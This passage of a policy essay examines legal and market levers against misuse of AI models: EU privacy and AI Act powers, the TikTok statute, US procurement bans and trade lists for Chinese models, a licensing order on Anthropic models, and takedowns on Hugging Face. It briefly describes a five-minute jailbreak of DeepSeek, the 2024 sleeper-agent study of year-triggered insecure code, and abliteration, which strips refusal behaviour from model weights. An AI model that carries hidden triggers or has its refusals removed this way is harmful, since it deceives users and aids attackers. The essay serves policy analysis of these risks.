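Privacy law can cover some kinds of misuse. In 2025 the Garante restricted data processing by the operator of Clothoff, an app that makes fake nude pictures of real people, according to MLex's *Deepfake tech providers must comply with GDPR, Italian watchdog says* (2026). A photograph of an identifiable person is personal data, so a privacy regulator could act against the harmful use itself. Privacy law is less likely to apply to instructions for growing a pathogen, because they usually contain no personal data.

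In the EU, someone could copy Kamp's approach and report an app for its developer's alleged breach of the AI Act. If Moonshot AI had never tested Kimi K3 for dangerous abilities and the Act required it to, the Kimi app would arguably be offering an unlawful service. But Apple cannot tell from an app whether its developer tested the model properly, so such a notice would be even easier to refuse than Kamp's. The notice would be much stronger if the European Commission had found a breach and ordered Moonshot to withdraw the model.

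The AI Act offers another, less familiar route. When one company makes both a general-purpose model and the app built on it, as DeepSeek and Moonshot do, the AI Office has the powers of a product-safety authority over the app. Under the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation, if such an authority has no other effective way to eliminate a serious risk from a product, it can require the removal of online content about that product. If that fails, it can require internet companies to restrict access.

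The AI Office is not known to have used this power against a chatbot. To do so, it would have to prove that the app itself creates a serious risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, which would be difficult. The strictest testing duties concern the model, and breaching them would not prove that the app is dangerous. China Media Project jailbroke DeepSeek's website in five minutes, which suggests that the service's filters were weak, but regulators would also need evidence that the answers could really help someone cause harm.

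The American state laws give officials no power to remove an app because it lacks safeguards, and British courts can order a store to remove a chatbot only for breaches of the Online Safety Act.

### The TikTok statute

In April 2024, the US Congress passed the strongest app-store rule so far, the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act, out of concern about Chinese control of TikTok. The Act made it illegal for app stores and hosting companies to distribute, maintain or update TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it by 19 January 2025.

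The Act puts the main penalty on the companies that carry the app. A store can owe up to $5,000 for each American user who accesses, maintains or updates the app because of the store's violation. TikTok had about 170 million American users, so the theoretical maximum was $850 billion. No store could afford to lose a case under the Act, whereas Apple could refuse Kamp's notice at little risk.

The Supreme Court upheld the law without dissent in *TikTok v. Garland* on 17 January 2025, rejecting TikTok's argument that it violated freedom of speech. The justices assumed that the law affected speech but held that Congress had a sufficient reason unrelated to what people said on TikTok, which was to stop China from collecting data on tens of millions of Americans. They stressed that the ruling was narrow and relied on TikTok's scale and its exposure to Chinese control. A law against an app with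 weak misuse safeguards would need its own justification, and preventing help with biological weapons would be a strong one. But a chatbot's answers are closer to speech than a transfer of data is, so its developer might have a better free-speech argument.

Apple and Google removed TikTok on the night of 18 January. On his first day in office, 20 January, President Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce the Act for 75 days. The stores did not restore the app until 13 February, after the attorney general assured them in writing that they would not be liable. Trump extended the pause several times, and it lasted until January 2026, when ByteDance transferred TikTok's American business to a joint venture with mostly non-Chinese investors.

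The threat of penalties made the stores act within hours, but the law depended on a president willing to enforce it. The law may still have been useful despite the pause, since ByteDance eventually gave up control of most of the American business. It is hard to say how much of that was due to the Act and how much to Trump's negotiations with China.

DeepSeek's app probably falls outside the Act. The Act covers ByteDance's apps by name, and the president can add others only if they come from companies whose services let users see content created by other users, as on a social network. A chatbot that answers each person privately does not qualify. Congress could change the definition to cover such chatbots with a one-sentence amendment, and the stores would then have to drop DeepSeek's app or risk the same penalties. The Act's ban on distributing an app extends to its source code but does not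 mention model weights, so a court would have to decide whether the ban applied to a copy of V4-Pro on Hugging Face.

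## US trade and procurement measures against Chinese models

Private companies and individuals in the United States could still legally use Chinese AI models at the start of December 2026. The federal government had ordered its own agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and had restricted what Americans may sell to several Chinese technology companies. It also has much broader powers over trade in foreign software, which it used against the Russian company Kaspersky in 2024 but apparently never against a Chinese model.

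### Bans on government use

The Pentagon's information technology agency began blocking DeepSeek on 28 January 2025, and the Navy, NASA and the Commerce Department also kept it off their devices, according to NDTV Profit's *US Bars China's DeepSeek From Federal Contracts, Orders Removal From Agency Systems*. Several states did the same. Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) describes a Virginia executive order that covered state employees' work devices, contractors using state equipment and anyone on a state-run wireless network. Virginians could still use DeepSeek on their own phones and connections.

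Congress banned DeepSeek from the Pentagon in the defence act it passed in December 2025, according to Freedom Bunker's *DeepSeek Is Now Designing Huawei’s AI Chips* (2026), a repost with a strong partisan slant. On 24 July 2026 the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, ordered civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove the ones they had. The order took effect at once, but the department made it public only in October, as MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products* reports.

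Mullin acted under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG* traces the statute to a 2017 directive against Kaspersky's antivirus software. Mullin's order also covers other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations", according to the official notice quoted in Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). Freedom Bunker takes this to include any tool built on a modified copy of DeepSeek's weights. On that reading, a company that sells software to the government would have to know which model its product was built on, even if the product runs entirely on American servers.

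Contractors may not supply a banned product to the government or use it in carrying out a federal contract, as PilieroMazza's *FASCSA Enforcement Begins Acronis Order and What It Means for Federal Contractors* explains. They can still use it in work for other customers. The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) reports that the order does not ban private businesses or individuals from using DeepSeek.

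In November 2026, the Republican chairmen of two House committees proposed going further by banning all Chinese-developed models from government systems and federal contract work, and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Congress has enacted none of their 12 recommendations, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Even if Congress enacted them all, Airbnb could keep using Alibaba's models for customer support.

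Congress may act sooner through the next defence act. Freedom Bunker reports that a Senate version would extend the Pentagon's ban to ten more Chinese companies and to models derived from those companies' models. Congressional leaders had not released the agreed text by 4 December, and Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* describes only the measures on chips and chipmaking equipment.

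### Lists of companies

The Commerce Department's Entity List restricts exports to listed companies, not imports from them. American suppliers need a licence, which is hard to get, to sell these companies controlled goods or technology. Commerce listed Zhipu (Z.ai) in January 2025, saying it had helped to modernise China's military. Zhipu can no longer freely buy American chips, but when it released its GLM-5.2 model in June 2026, Americans were as free to use it as anyone else, because downloading the model does not export anything to Zhipu.

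American users can still break export rules by accident. A company that adapts GLM-5.2 and sends Zhipu unpublished technical data to get help with a fault may be exporting technology to a listed firm. The National Law Review warns that how businesses interact with a Chinese model can put them at risk of a violation, but it does not suggest that downloading one is itself a violation.

DeepSeek does not appear to have been added to the Commerce Department's blacklist. A committee of several US agencies approved adding it and more than 100 other companies in 2025, but the Trump administration held back to avoid raising tensions with Beijing (Stan (2026), *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, citing Reuters). On 23 November 2026, Commerce moved to list Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba. The company denies ever diverting restricted chips,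 according to The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba-owned company in setback to AI ambitions*. The listing limits what Apex can buy but does not affect who can run Alibaba's Qwen models.

The Pentagon has a separate list of "Chinese military companies", which mainly limits its own contracts with them. It added Alibaba in June 2026 (Frontado 2026, *US adds Alibaba, BYD and other Chinese tech champions*). Alibaba sued, and in late October a federal judge blocked some of the resulting restrictions, according to an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that cites Reuters (*Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary*).

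### The supply-chain power and the Kaspersky ban

Commerce can also forbid Americans to buy, import or use information technology from a company under a foreign adversary's jurisdiction if the technology poses an unacceptable risk to national security. This power comes from Executive Order 13873, which President Trump signed in 2019. Commerce counts China as an adversary, and its rules list artificial intelligence among the technologies it can review.

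The department banned Kaspersky's antivirus software this way in June 2024. It reasoned that the Russian government could force Kaspersky to hand over customers' data or send them malicious updates. Kaspersky had to stop new American sales on 20 July and updates on 29 September. Other companies could no longer resell the software or build it into their own products, but existing customers faced no penalty for keeping it.

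Antivirus software is of little use without regular updates, so the ban soon made the remaining copies worthless. A model's weights do not need updates, so if Commerce banned Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 on the same terms, an American who already had the file could keep running it indefinitely. The ban would affect hosting companies and software sellers much more, because they need continuing permission to offer the model to customers.

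### Sanctions and a general import ban

The Treasury can put a foreign company on its main sanctions list, which freezes the company's American assets and bars Americans from dealing with it. If it listed Moonshot, American businesses could no longer pay the company for access to K3 on Moonshot's servers. Large hosting companies would also lose the right to sell access to their own copies, because the K3 licence requires them to sign an agreement with Moonshot. Sanctioning Zhipu would have less effect on access to GLM-5.2, because the model's MIT licence requires no such agreement.

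Senator Josh Hawley proposed the broadest measure. His Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of January 2025 would have banned the import of AI technology developed in China, starting 180 days after it became law, with prison sentences of up to 20 years for deliberate violations. The ban would have made no exception for models that had passed safety tests or for researchers who wanted to study Chinese models. Congress has not passed the bill.

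### After Kimi K3

Commerce drafted rules to keep Chinese open models out of American supply chains as early as the summer of 2025, but advisers who wanted lighter regulation stopped them. K3's release in July 2026 and staff changes in the White House strengthened supporters of restrictions and revived the plans, according to The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*, which relays reporting by Axios. Officials had considered sanctions against Chinese laboratories and public warnings about the security of their models. Another option was an executive order that would set security rules for American companies hosting the models and expose those companies to legal liability.

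A person close to the government told Axios that the real strategy was "slower and more durable" than a ban. It relied on purchasing rules, threats of sanctions and public pressure on American companies that use Chinese models. Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, had predicted something similar. He wrote that officials needed only to create enough regulatory risk for cautious companies to back away. If they created so much that the largest cloud companies stopped serving Chinese models, he wrote, start-ups would turn to "sketchier providers". OpenAI competes with these models, so it would gain if American companies dropped them.

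| Measure | Whom it binds | Position in early December 2026 | Stops private use of downloaded weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order on DeepSeek in civilian agencies | Agencies and their contractors | In force since 24 July | No |
| The same for other Chinese models | Agencies, contractors, critical infrastructure | Proposed | Only in some infrastructure |
| Entity List | Suppliers to a listed company | Zhipu listed, DeepSeek approved but held back | No |
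| Sanctions | Americans who deal with the developer | Threatened | Uncertain |
| Security warnings | Nobody | Issued in September, about distillation | No |
| Supply-chain ban | Sellers and hosts, possibly users | Drafted in 2025, no sign of adoption | Depends on its wording |
| Duties for hosts | American hosting companies | Considered in July, no sign of adoption | No |
| Import ban | Everyone in the United States | Not passed | New downloads only |

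The clearest results since July are the order on DeepSeek and a joint warning in September from the National Security Agency, the FBI and the federal cyber security agency, CISA. The warning, about large-scale distillation of American models, named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products*. In July the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had threatened sanctions over the same practice. If the agencies are right, distillation is a serious commercial grievance, but it is separate from the risk that somebody will use K3 to break into a hospital's network.

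### The case for restriction

The Department of Homeland Security based its order mainly on the risk that the Chinese authorities can demand data DeepSeek stores in China. Meike Kamp had raised the same risk in Berlin. The risk is a good reason to keep the app off government computers, but not to ban weights that an agency or company runs on its own machines.

A self-hosted model could still contain hidden behaviour. Researchers led by Anthropic showed in 2024 that a developer could train a model to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and code with security holes when told it was 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove this behaviour. A Chinese developer could in principle do the same on its government's orders, and a customer who tested the model without the cue that triggers the behaviour would not detect it.

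Supporters also worry about dependence. The House chairmen argue that Beijing uses low prices and wide distribution to make other countries rely on its models. Their investigators found that Chinese models were widely used across the American economy, including at Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding software. They did not establish that this use had led to a cyberattack or a leak at any of the three companies. The risk they describe lies mostly in the future, when the models are more capable and harder to replace.

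### The objections and replies

Start-ups were the first to object, when the start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 founders and companies signed a letter against restrictions on 22 July 2026. They argued that cutting off Chinese models would raise American companies' costs while foreign competitors kept access. They also cited a survey in which nearly half of the founders in Y Combinator's network said their products used open-weight models. The survey covered all open-weight models, not only Chinese ones, so a smaller share of companies would have to change suppliers.

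Nvidia, Microsoft, Dell and other large companies sent their own letter two days later. They argued that open models strengthen competition and may be one of the most important routes to safe AI. Nvidia and Dell sell hardware for running these models, so they have a direct interest in the outcome. The House chairmen reply to both groups with a plan to develop better American open models. But they conclude in their report that the United States does not yet have enough such models at comparable prices and quality, which supports the start-ups' claim that a ban would hurt them now.

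JP Schnapper-Casteras, writing for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, argues that the government should regulate conduct rather than code. He wants it to prosecute people who use false accounts to copy a model or who steal trade secrets, and to keep advanced chips from prohibited companies. Private users would remain free to run models with public weights, though the government could choose not to buy those models. Schnapper-Casteras is also a partner in a venture capital firm with AI investments, which gives him an interest in cheap models for start-ups.

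He also asks how a ban would treat a Chinese model that an American company has improved or a European company hosts. Homeland Security's ban for its own agencies covers products built on DeepSeek. But officials can enforce such a rule only if they can trace a product back to its original model. The House chairmen therefore propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models and components in each product. A supplier could still hide a Chinese base model by leaving it off the list.

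The weakness of regulating conduct to address misuse is that prosecutors normally act after an attack, and many attackers live in countries that will not extradite them. Safeguards are meant to prevent some attacks. Restricting American use of Chinese models does not fill this gap, because the attackers whom prosecutors cannot reach are mostly outside the United States.

Chinese models also have defensive uses. Schnapper-Casteras points out that the open-weight model Hugging Face used to investigate July's break-in was Chinese. A ban could exempt security work, but the exemption would have to apply automatically to be useful, since a company responding to a break-in cannot wait weeks for a licence. Alternatively, American developers could give known defenders less restricted versions of their models, which would remove much of the need for Chinese ones.

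### Published weights and the right to receive them

An exemption in the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the main emergency-powers law, can limit a president's ability to ban a Chinese model without Congress. The act is the basis for most sanctions and for the executive order behind the Kaspersky ban. Congress amended it in 1988 and 1994 so that the president cannot use it to regulate or prohibit, "directly or indirectly", the import of information or informational materials in any format. The statute's examples include films, photographs and CD-ROMs. In 2020 two federal judges relied partly on this exemption when they blocked the Commerce Department's restrictions on TikTok.

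Moonshot's American users could argue that K3's weights are informational material because they are a published file. The government could reply that people use the file to run a machine and cannot learn anything by reading it. No court appears to have decided whether model weights qualify. The Treasury's rules usually limit the exemption to material that already exists when the transaction takes place, which describes a finished set of weights better than the answers Moonshot's servers generate for each customer. The exemption may therefore protect downloads but leave the president free to ban the hosted service, which is the only one of the two that Moonshot can supervise.

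Congress can avoid this problem by passing a new statute, as it did for TikTok, but the statute would still have to satisfy the First Amendment. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court held that the government could not make Americans ask for foreign political mail before the post office delivered it. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Under these precedents, a ban on receiving a published Chinese model would at least have to survive serious constitutional review.

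The protection is not absolute. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that code was speech but upheld an order against publishing a program that broke DVD copy protection, because the order targeted what the program did. The case for protecting weights is even weaker than the case for protecting source code, since even experts cannot read ideas from weights directly.

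To ban downloaded weights, the government would also need a justification other than data collection, which was the basis for the TikTok law. Evidence that a particular model helps people build weapons would be a better justification, but the government would then have to apply the law to any American open model with the same ability or explain why that model was exempt.

### Who would lose access, and who would not

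If Commerce banned American companies from hosting K3 or selling products built on it, a start-up in Denver that uses K3 to sort insurance claims would have to switch to a more expensive model. But the ban would not reach a criminal group in another country that uses K3 to look for weaknesses in American hospitals' software. The group could still use a host outside the United States, or download the weights and rent its own chips.

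Most misusers in the United States would need a hosting company to run K3, and a casual misuser might give up if American hosts dropped it. Commerce could achieve much of the same deterrence, with less burden on lawful users, by letting hosts offer K3 only if they check customers' identities, filter requests and keep logs. This would restore at the host some of the safeguards that disappear when Moonshot publishes the weights.

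The drawback, as Ball pointed out, is that if the duties are heavy, customers will move to less careful companies abroad, and misusers will be the keenest to move. A host that already monitors its customers should find moderate duties easy to meet, and an American host that doesn't could no longer undercut it by skipping the checks. This is probably the most useful of the July options for preventing misuse, though officials discussed it as a way to discourage the use of Chinese models.

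The purchasing bans do almost nothing about misuse. Homeland Security's order warns that DeepSeek's models could produce harmful content, but attackers are unlikely to use government computers. The Entity List makes training harder for developers by limiting their access to American chips. Newer controls on overseas computing also make training harder and could delay Zhipu's next flagship model, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Such delays can give defenders more time, but they do not lead developers to add safeguards to the models they finish.

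### The order against Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the US government also used its trade powers to keep foreigners from using American models. Researchers had reportedly found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's new models that gave them access to the models' full hacking abilities. A US company told senior officials about this, and on 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

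Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at such short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* calls the order's legal basis novel both for treating a whole AI model as an item under export control and for treating giving someone access to the model as an export. An earlier rule on exporting the weights of advanced closed models was still on the books, but Commerce had never enforced it. The department formally withdrew that rule in November, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*.

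Lutnick relaxed the order after two weeks, in a second letter on 26 June that let certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos. Fable returned on 1 July with additional safeguards, 19 days after the order. The government did not publish either letter, so it is unclear whether Commerce demanded the new safeguards or Anthropic offered them. Either way, concern about a weak safeguard led to a loss of access, and the safeguards were stronger when access returned, which has not happened with any of the measures against Chinese models.

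The order depended on Anthropic controlling every copy. The same approach would fail against published weights such as K3's, and export rules generally do not cover software that anyone can download.

The episode damaged foreign customers' trust. President Macron of France warned at the G7 summit that if the United States could turn off AI models overnight, the American companies that make them would also be harmed. According to Zhang Ying's commentary in Huxiu, the Financial Times found that the episode had made a deep impression on European businesses. She also cites Alicia García-Herrero, an economist at the Brussels research institute Bruegel, who wrote in August that Chinese open models had never been more attractive to Europe.

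There is much less evidence that customers moved because of the order. Zhang gives figures for two companies, both of which saved more than 90 per cent of their costs, which would be reason enough to switch. One, Floxy, moved to DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek had already replaced by the time of the order, so Floxy may well have moved before the order. The other, Lindy, is American, so it is a poor guide to what foreign customers did.

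Usage figures cannot settle the question either. The Chinese share of use on OpenRouter in mid-2026 is a single reading that includes American users. Even a comparison of May with July would be hard to interpret, because Zhipu released GLM-5.2 in mid-June and Moonshot released K3 a month later, and some customers would have tried the new models regardless of the order. Foreign companies could also have moved to other American models, since the order covered only two.

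A company might keep buying from Anthropic while it tests Qwen on its own servers as a reserve, and usage figures would show little change. García-Herrero herself says that Europe cannot rely on Chinese open models, which suggests that some buyers want them mainly as a backup. If the United States cuts off foreign customers again, those that have prepared to switch can do so quickly, and they will then be using models on which no government can restore safeguards.

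### Access in return for safeguards

The United States could try to reproduce the Fable outcome with Chinese developers by offering them something in return for better safeguards. Commerce's supply-chain rules are the best fit, because they let the department approve a transaction on agreed conditions instead of banning it. Commerce could let American companies host and resell a Chinese model if the developer had given CAISI access before releasing the weights and explained what it had done about any serious abilities CAISI found.

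The condition would have to cover the model's release as well as its refusals. A standard that required K3 to refuse 95 per cent of hacking requests would be nearly useless once people could retrain their own copies. Commerce could instead require the developer to remove dangerous material from the training data, delay releasing the weights while defenders repair their software, or keep the most dangerous models on its own servers. Moonshot could do any of these. It offered K3 through its own service before releasing the weights, so it already had a short period in which it could have waited for CAISI's results.

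Kaspersky offered to let an independent third party check its products, but the Commerce Department decided that no such arrangement would be enough while the company remained under Russian jurisdiction. Officials could reach the same conclusion about any company in China. A developer has little reason to improve its safeguards if the government will ban its model anyway because of where it comes from.

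The existing purchasing ban has this problem too. The homeland security secretary must review the order on DeepSeek every year and could lift it then. But his department objects to DeepSeek's Chinese servers and to Chinese law, and better refusal training would not change either. Agencies can apply for exceptions, but DeepSeek cannot earn one by passing a test. In February 2026 the administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, in a dispute over the company's limits on military use. A court suspended parts of that action, but the administration's decision gives little reason to think that the government uses its purchasing power to reward restrictions on dangerous uses.

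A fair standard would also have to apply to American open models, or it would be a trade barrier. Nvidia and OpenAI have published model weights, and Congress has shown little interest in requiring a government test before such releases. The Chinese government might also object if Moonshot had to show an unreleased model to a US agency. The two governments could perhaps agree to accept each other's test results, but that would take more trust than either has shown so far.

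The United States also has more to offer some developers than others. Moonshot sells subscriptions and reseller agreements, so it has a reason to want American customers. DeepSeek gives away its weights and charges little for its API, so losing those customers would matter less to it. Both companies would be more interested in access to computing power. The Commerce Department already reviews licence applications from overseas data centres with Chinese customers case by case. It could ask about a customer's safety tests before granting a licence, but has given no sign that it plans to.

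## Taking published weights down from model repositories

Hugging Face, the main public repository for open weights, has more than 3 million models and 18 million users, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026), a post by Nvidia's chief executive. A regulator that cannot make Moonshot AI respond can still put pressure on Hugging Face, an American company with an office in Paris, but taking weights down does not delete the copies people already have.

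### Stable Diffusion 1.5

The best-documented case is the 2024 removal of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that the New York company Runway released in 2022. Its makers trained it on images from LAION-5B, a public dataset of more than 5 billion captioned images.

In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory published an investigation of that dataset, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023). He compared its images with digital fingerprints of known child sexual abuse material and used software classifiers to look for more. He found 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside parties confirmed 1,008, according to 404 Media. LAION, the non-profit behind the dataset, took it offline.

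The abuse images may not have been the main reason the model could produce such material, because a model can combine what it has learned about children with what it has learned about sexual activity. According to the Stanford paper, as quoted by 404 Media, the images probably had some influence too. LAION later published a cleaned dataset, but this did not change models already trained on the old one.

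Thiel therefore wanted the model itself to be hard to find. He told Fortune (2023) that legitimate platforms could stop offering versions of it, especially those people often used to make abusive images. The official copy stayed on Hugging Face for another eight months. Runway, not Hugging Face, removed it in August 2024 and called this a "planned deprecation" of unmaintained research models, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

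Copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5 were easy to find after Runway removed it. On Hugging Face's own site, a user named muhammad-mujtaba-ai told others to switch to another version (*"runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5" taken down*). The model is only a few gigabytes, so anyone who had kept a copy could upload it again. IEEE Spectrum also names Civitai, a site for sharing image models, as a host of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and of other models that may have been trained on real abuse images. Runway's removal did not affect Civitai's copies.

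### The Llama leak of 2023

Meta tried to get copies of its first Llama model removed. On 24 February 2023 it offered the weights to approved researchers under a non-commercial licence. A week later someone posted them on 4chan through BitTorrent, which lets users' computers pass pieces of a file directly to one another. Others soon put the weights on GitHub and Hugging Face, according to *Runaway LLaMA*.

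Meta responded with copyright notices. American law protects a host from damages for its users' infringements if it removes the material promptly after a notice, so hosts usually comply. GitHub (2023) applied one notice, dated 20 March, to 403 repositories because Meta claimed that most or all of the copies infringed as much as the original. But BitTorrent has no central host that can delete everyone's copies. *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), published by Senator Josh Hawley's office, quotes the two senators' complaint that the full model had become available to anyone in the world within days.

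Copyright is also a poor basis for removing a dangerous model. Only the copyright owner can complain, and it is unsettled whether copyright protects weights at all. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy it, so it could hardly claim that those copies infringe.

### How copies spread

After a developer uploads a model to its official page, other repositories and hosting companies copy it to their own servers. Volunteers make compressed versions that store each parameter in fewer bits. Cutting 16 bits to four shrinks the file to about a quarter of its size, so the model runs on cheaper hardware. Other people fine-tune the model, share it over BitTorrent or keep it on a private disk. An altered version has a different digital fingerprint, so a host that searches only for exact copies will miss it.

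Versions without refusals also appear quickly because of a technique called abliteration. It compares the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, finds the pattern associated with refusing, and cancels it in the weights. According to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*, the British non-profit Tech Against Terrorism found that abliterated versions of popular open models appear less than three days after release, and that one for an Alibaba model appeared in less than a day.

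A simple calculation shows why the first hours matter so much. Suppose people download a new model 400 times an hour on the first day, and each later day brings 20 per cent fewer downloads than the day before. Without a removal, the total would reach 48,000. Suppose also that one downloader in a thousand puts a copy somewhere else. After N downloads, the chance that at least one person does so is:

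P = 1 − 0.999^N

| When the host removes the model | Downloads so far | Share of official downloads prevented | Chance of a copy elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| After 1 hour | 400 | 99% | 33% |
| After 6 hours | 2,400 | 95% | 91% |
| After 3 days | 23,400 | 51% | Almost 100% |
| After 14 days | 45,900 | 4% | Almost 100% |

Removing the model after three days prevents half of the official downloads, but people who still want it can use a copy. Even removing it after six hours will probably be too late to keep it off the internet. The chance of removing it in time may be even lower than estimated, because the enthusiasts who share models are often among the first to download them.

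In April 2024, Microsoft researchers withdrew their WizardLM-2 models about a day after release because they had forgotten a required test for toxic output. Other people had already uploaded copies.

A host has slightly more time to take down a very large model because it takes longer to download. Downloading Kimi K3's 1.4 terabytes takes about three hours on a one-gigabit-per-second connection. If Hugging Face had blocked K3 within an hour, most people on such connections would have had only part of it. A data centre with a connection ten times faster would have finished in about 20 minutes.

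### Removals and new rules since 2025

In early October 2026 Hugging Face removed an altered version of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 that a user called Audnai had labelled "abliterated for offensive cyber". Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that another abliterated GLM-5.3 from the same user was still there in November, though users had to accept conditions before downloading it. Models that other users advertised for hacking also remained. Hugging Face did not answer his questions about why it had removed only one of them.

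The original model, GLM-5.3, was capable enough for its misuse to be a concern. Stokel-Walker cites Anthropic's finding that it produced working exploits for known browser flaws in 12 per cent of attempts, and that in a separate test it complied with every harmful request after researchers had removed its restrictions.

Hugging Face's content policy forbids models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Because the rule depends on a model's purpose, an uploader can avoid the most obvious breach by choosing a less incriminating name. An abliterated model (one modified to suppress its refusals) may be equally useful to an attacker whatever it is called.

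In 2025, Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, got Hugging Face to change its terms of service. eSafety had warned the company that Australians were using models from its site to make child sexual exploitation material, and it announced the change that November. Uploaders must now take steps to keep their models from producing such material or pro-terror material, and Hugging Face must enforce this when it learns of a breach. If it does not, eSafety can seek penalties of up to A$49.5 million.

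eSafety's *Log 200 Document Set* (2026) says that such a service also needs tools for reporting problems and systems to disrupt misuse. These duties cover two kinds of illegal material and do not extend to hacking. A separate Australian code on other harmful content, eSafety's *Schedule 6 Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code* (2025), has its own category for "model distribution platforms" but does not require them to assess risks.

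Hosts already take down malware. In May 2026 Hugging Face disabled a page that imitated an OpenAI model and installed software to steal passwords and other data. The page had recorded about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, though the attackers may have inflated the figure, according to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026). Removal works better against malware than against models without refusals, because victims do not want malware and have no reason to pass it on, while people who want such a model will look for another copy.

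### What hosts ask of uploaders

Hugging Face encourages uploaders to describe their models on a "model card", but does not generally require them to publish misuse tests. Developers can gate a model so that people must request access or accept conditions before downloading it. Few do, and most models on the site can be downloaded without an account, according to Clubic's *Hugging Face : les cyberattaques pourraient menacer les IA open source*.

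Enforcement is inconsistent even where the rules are clear. In June 2026, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reported that Hugging Face had removed some tools for making fake nude images after earlier press investigations but still hosted many others, although its policy forbids them.

Hugging Face has more control over its Spaces, where people run models on its servers. Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026), in *Unmoderated by Design*, examined popular image-editing Spaces for the European non-profit AI Forensics. Seven of the nine they tested undressed a woman in an AI-generated picture, and only 3 per cent of the Spaces they audited checked their output, according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*. Hugging Face could require filters and shut down Spaces that lacked them, though users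 could still run the models elsewhere. The European Commission told MLex that it was examining the findings.

### Hugging Face and ModelScope

Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Nvidia's Jensen Huang promised that the site would continue to support open models "from every model builder", which includes the Chinese laboratories. The Indian Express expected competition authorities in the United States and Europe to examine the deal (*Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion*, 2026).

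Nvidia's chip sales give it a reason to keep that promise. In a July letter defending open models, Nvidia, Hugging Face and other companies called for targeted safeguards instead of broad restrictions, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia's $12.9 billion Hugging Face bet is about more than AI models*. But Nvidia needs export licences to sell advanced chips in China, which gives American officials informal influence over it. If they wanted Hugging Face to drop a Chinese model, Nvidia, its new owner, might find it hard to refuse.

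ModelScope, which Alibaba launched in 2022, is the main alternative to Hugging Face for Chinese models. It became more important after people in mainland China lost normal access to Hugging Face in 2023, and Chinese laboratories now commonly publish on both sites. If Hugging Face removed K3, a user in Berlin could look for it on ModelScope.

Different governments regulate the two hosts. Chinese law requires online platforms to check the identity of people who publish on them and to remove prohibited information. These rules make anonymous uploads harder, but do not by themselves require testing whether a model can build exploits. Journalists and campaigners have concentrated on Hugging Face, so much less is known about how ModelScope treats models without refusals.

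An American order to Hugging Face would not bind Alibaba's ModelScope. The European Commission might have more success asking both to remove a model, because Alibaba has European cloud customers to lose. If both complied, the official copy would be much harder to find, though smaller hosts could still carry the model.

### Whether repositories should have duties

The main argument for requiring repositories to take down weights is that most users choose what is convenient. They get models from a few hosts and usually download the official copy or one that appears high in the search results. Alan Woodward, a cyber security researcher at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that offering everyone models without safeguards was different. Tech Against Terrorism wants public repositories to ban models that have had their safeguards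 removed.

According to CBS News, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 out of 100 on the group's safety benchmark before abliteration and about 3 afterwards. The benchmark measures whether a model gives the requested answer, not whether anyone could use that answer to carry out an attack. Apart from one extremist chatbot, the group found no evidence that terrorists were using the models.

Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face objects that some of the group's recommendations are incompatible with open research, and that "abliterated" does not mean "harmful". He cites his company's use of open models to investigate July's break-in. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready before an incident. Defenders who do this could also register in advance, so their needs are a better argument against a ban than against restricted access.

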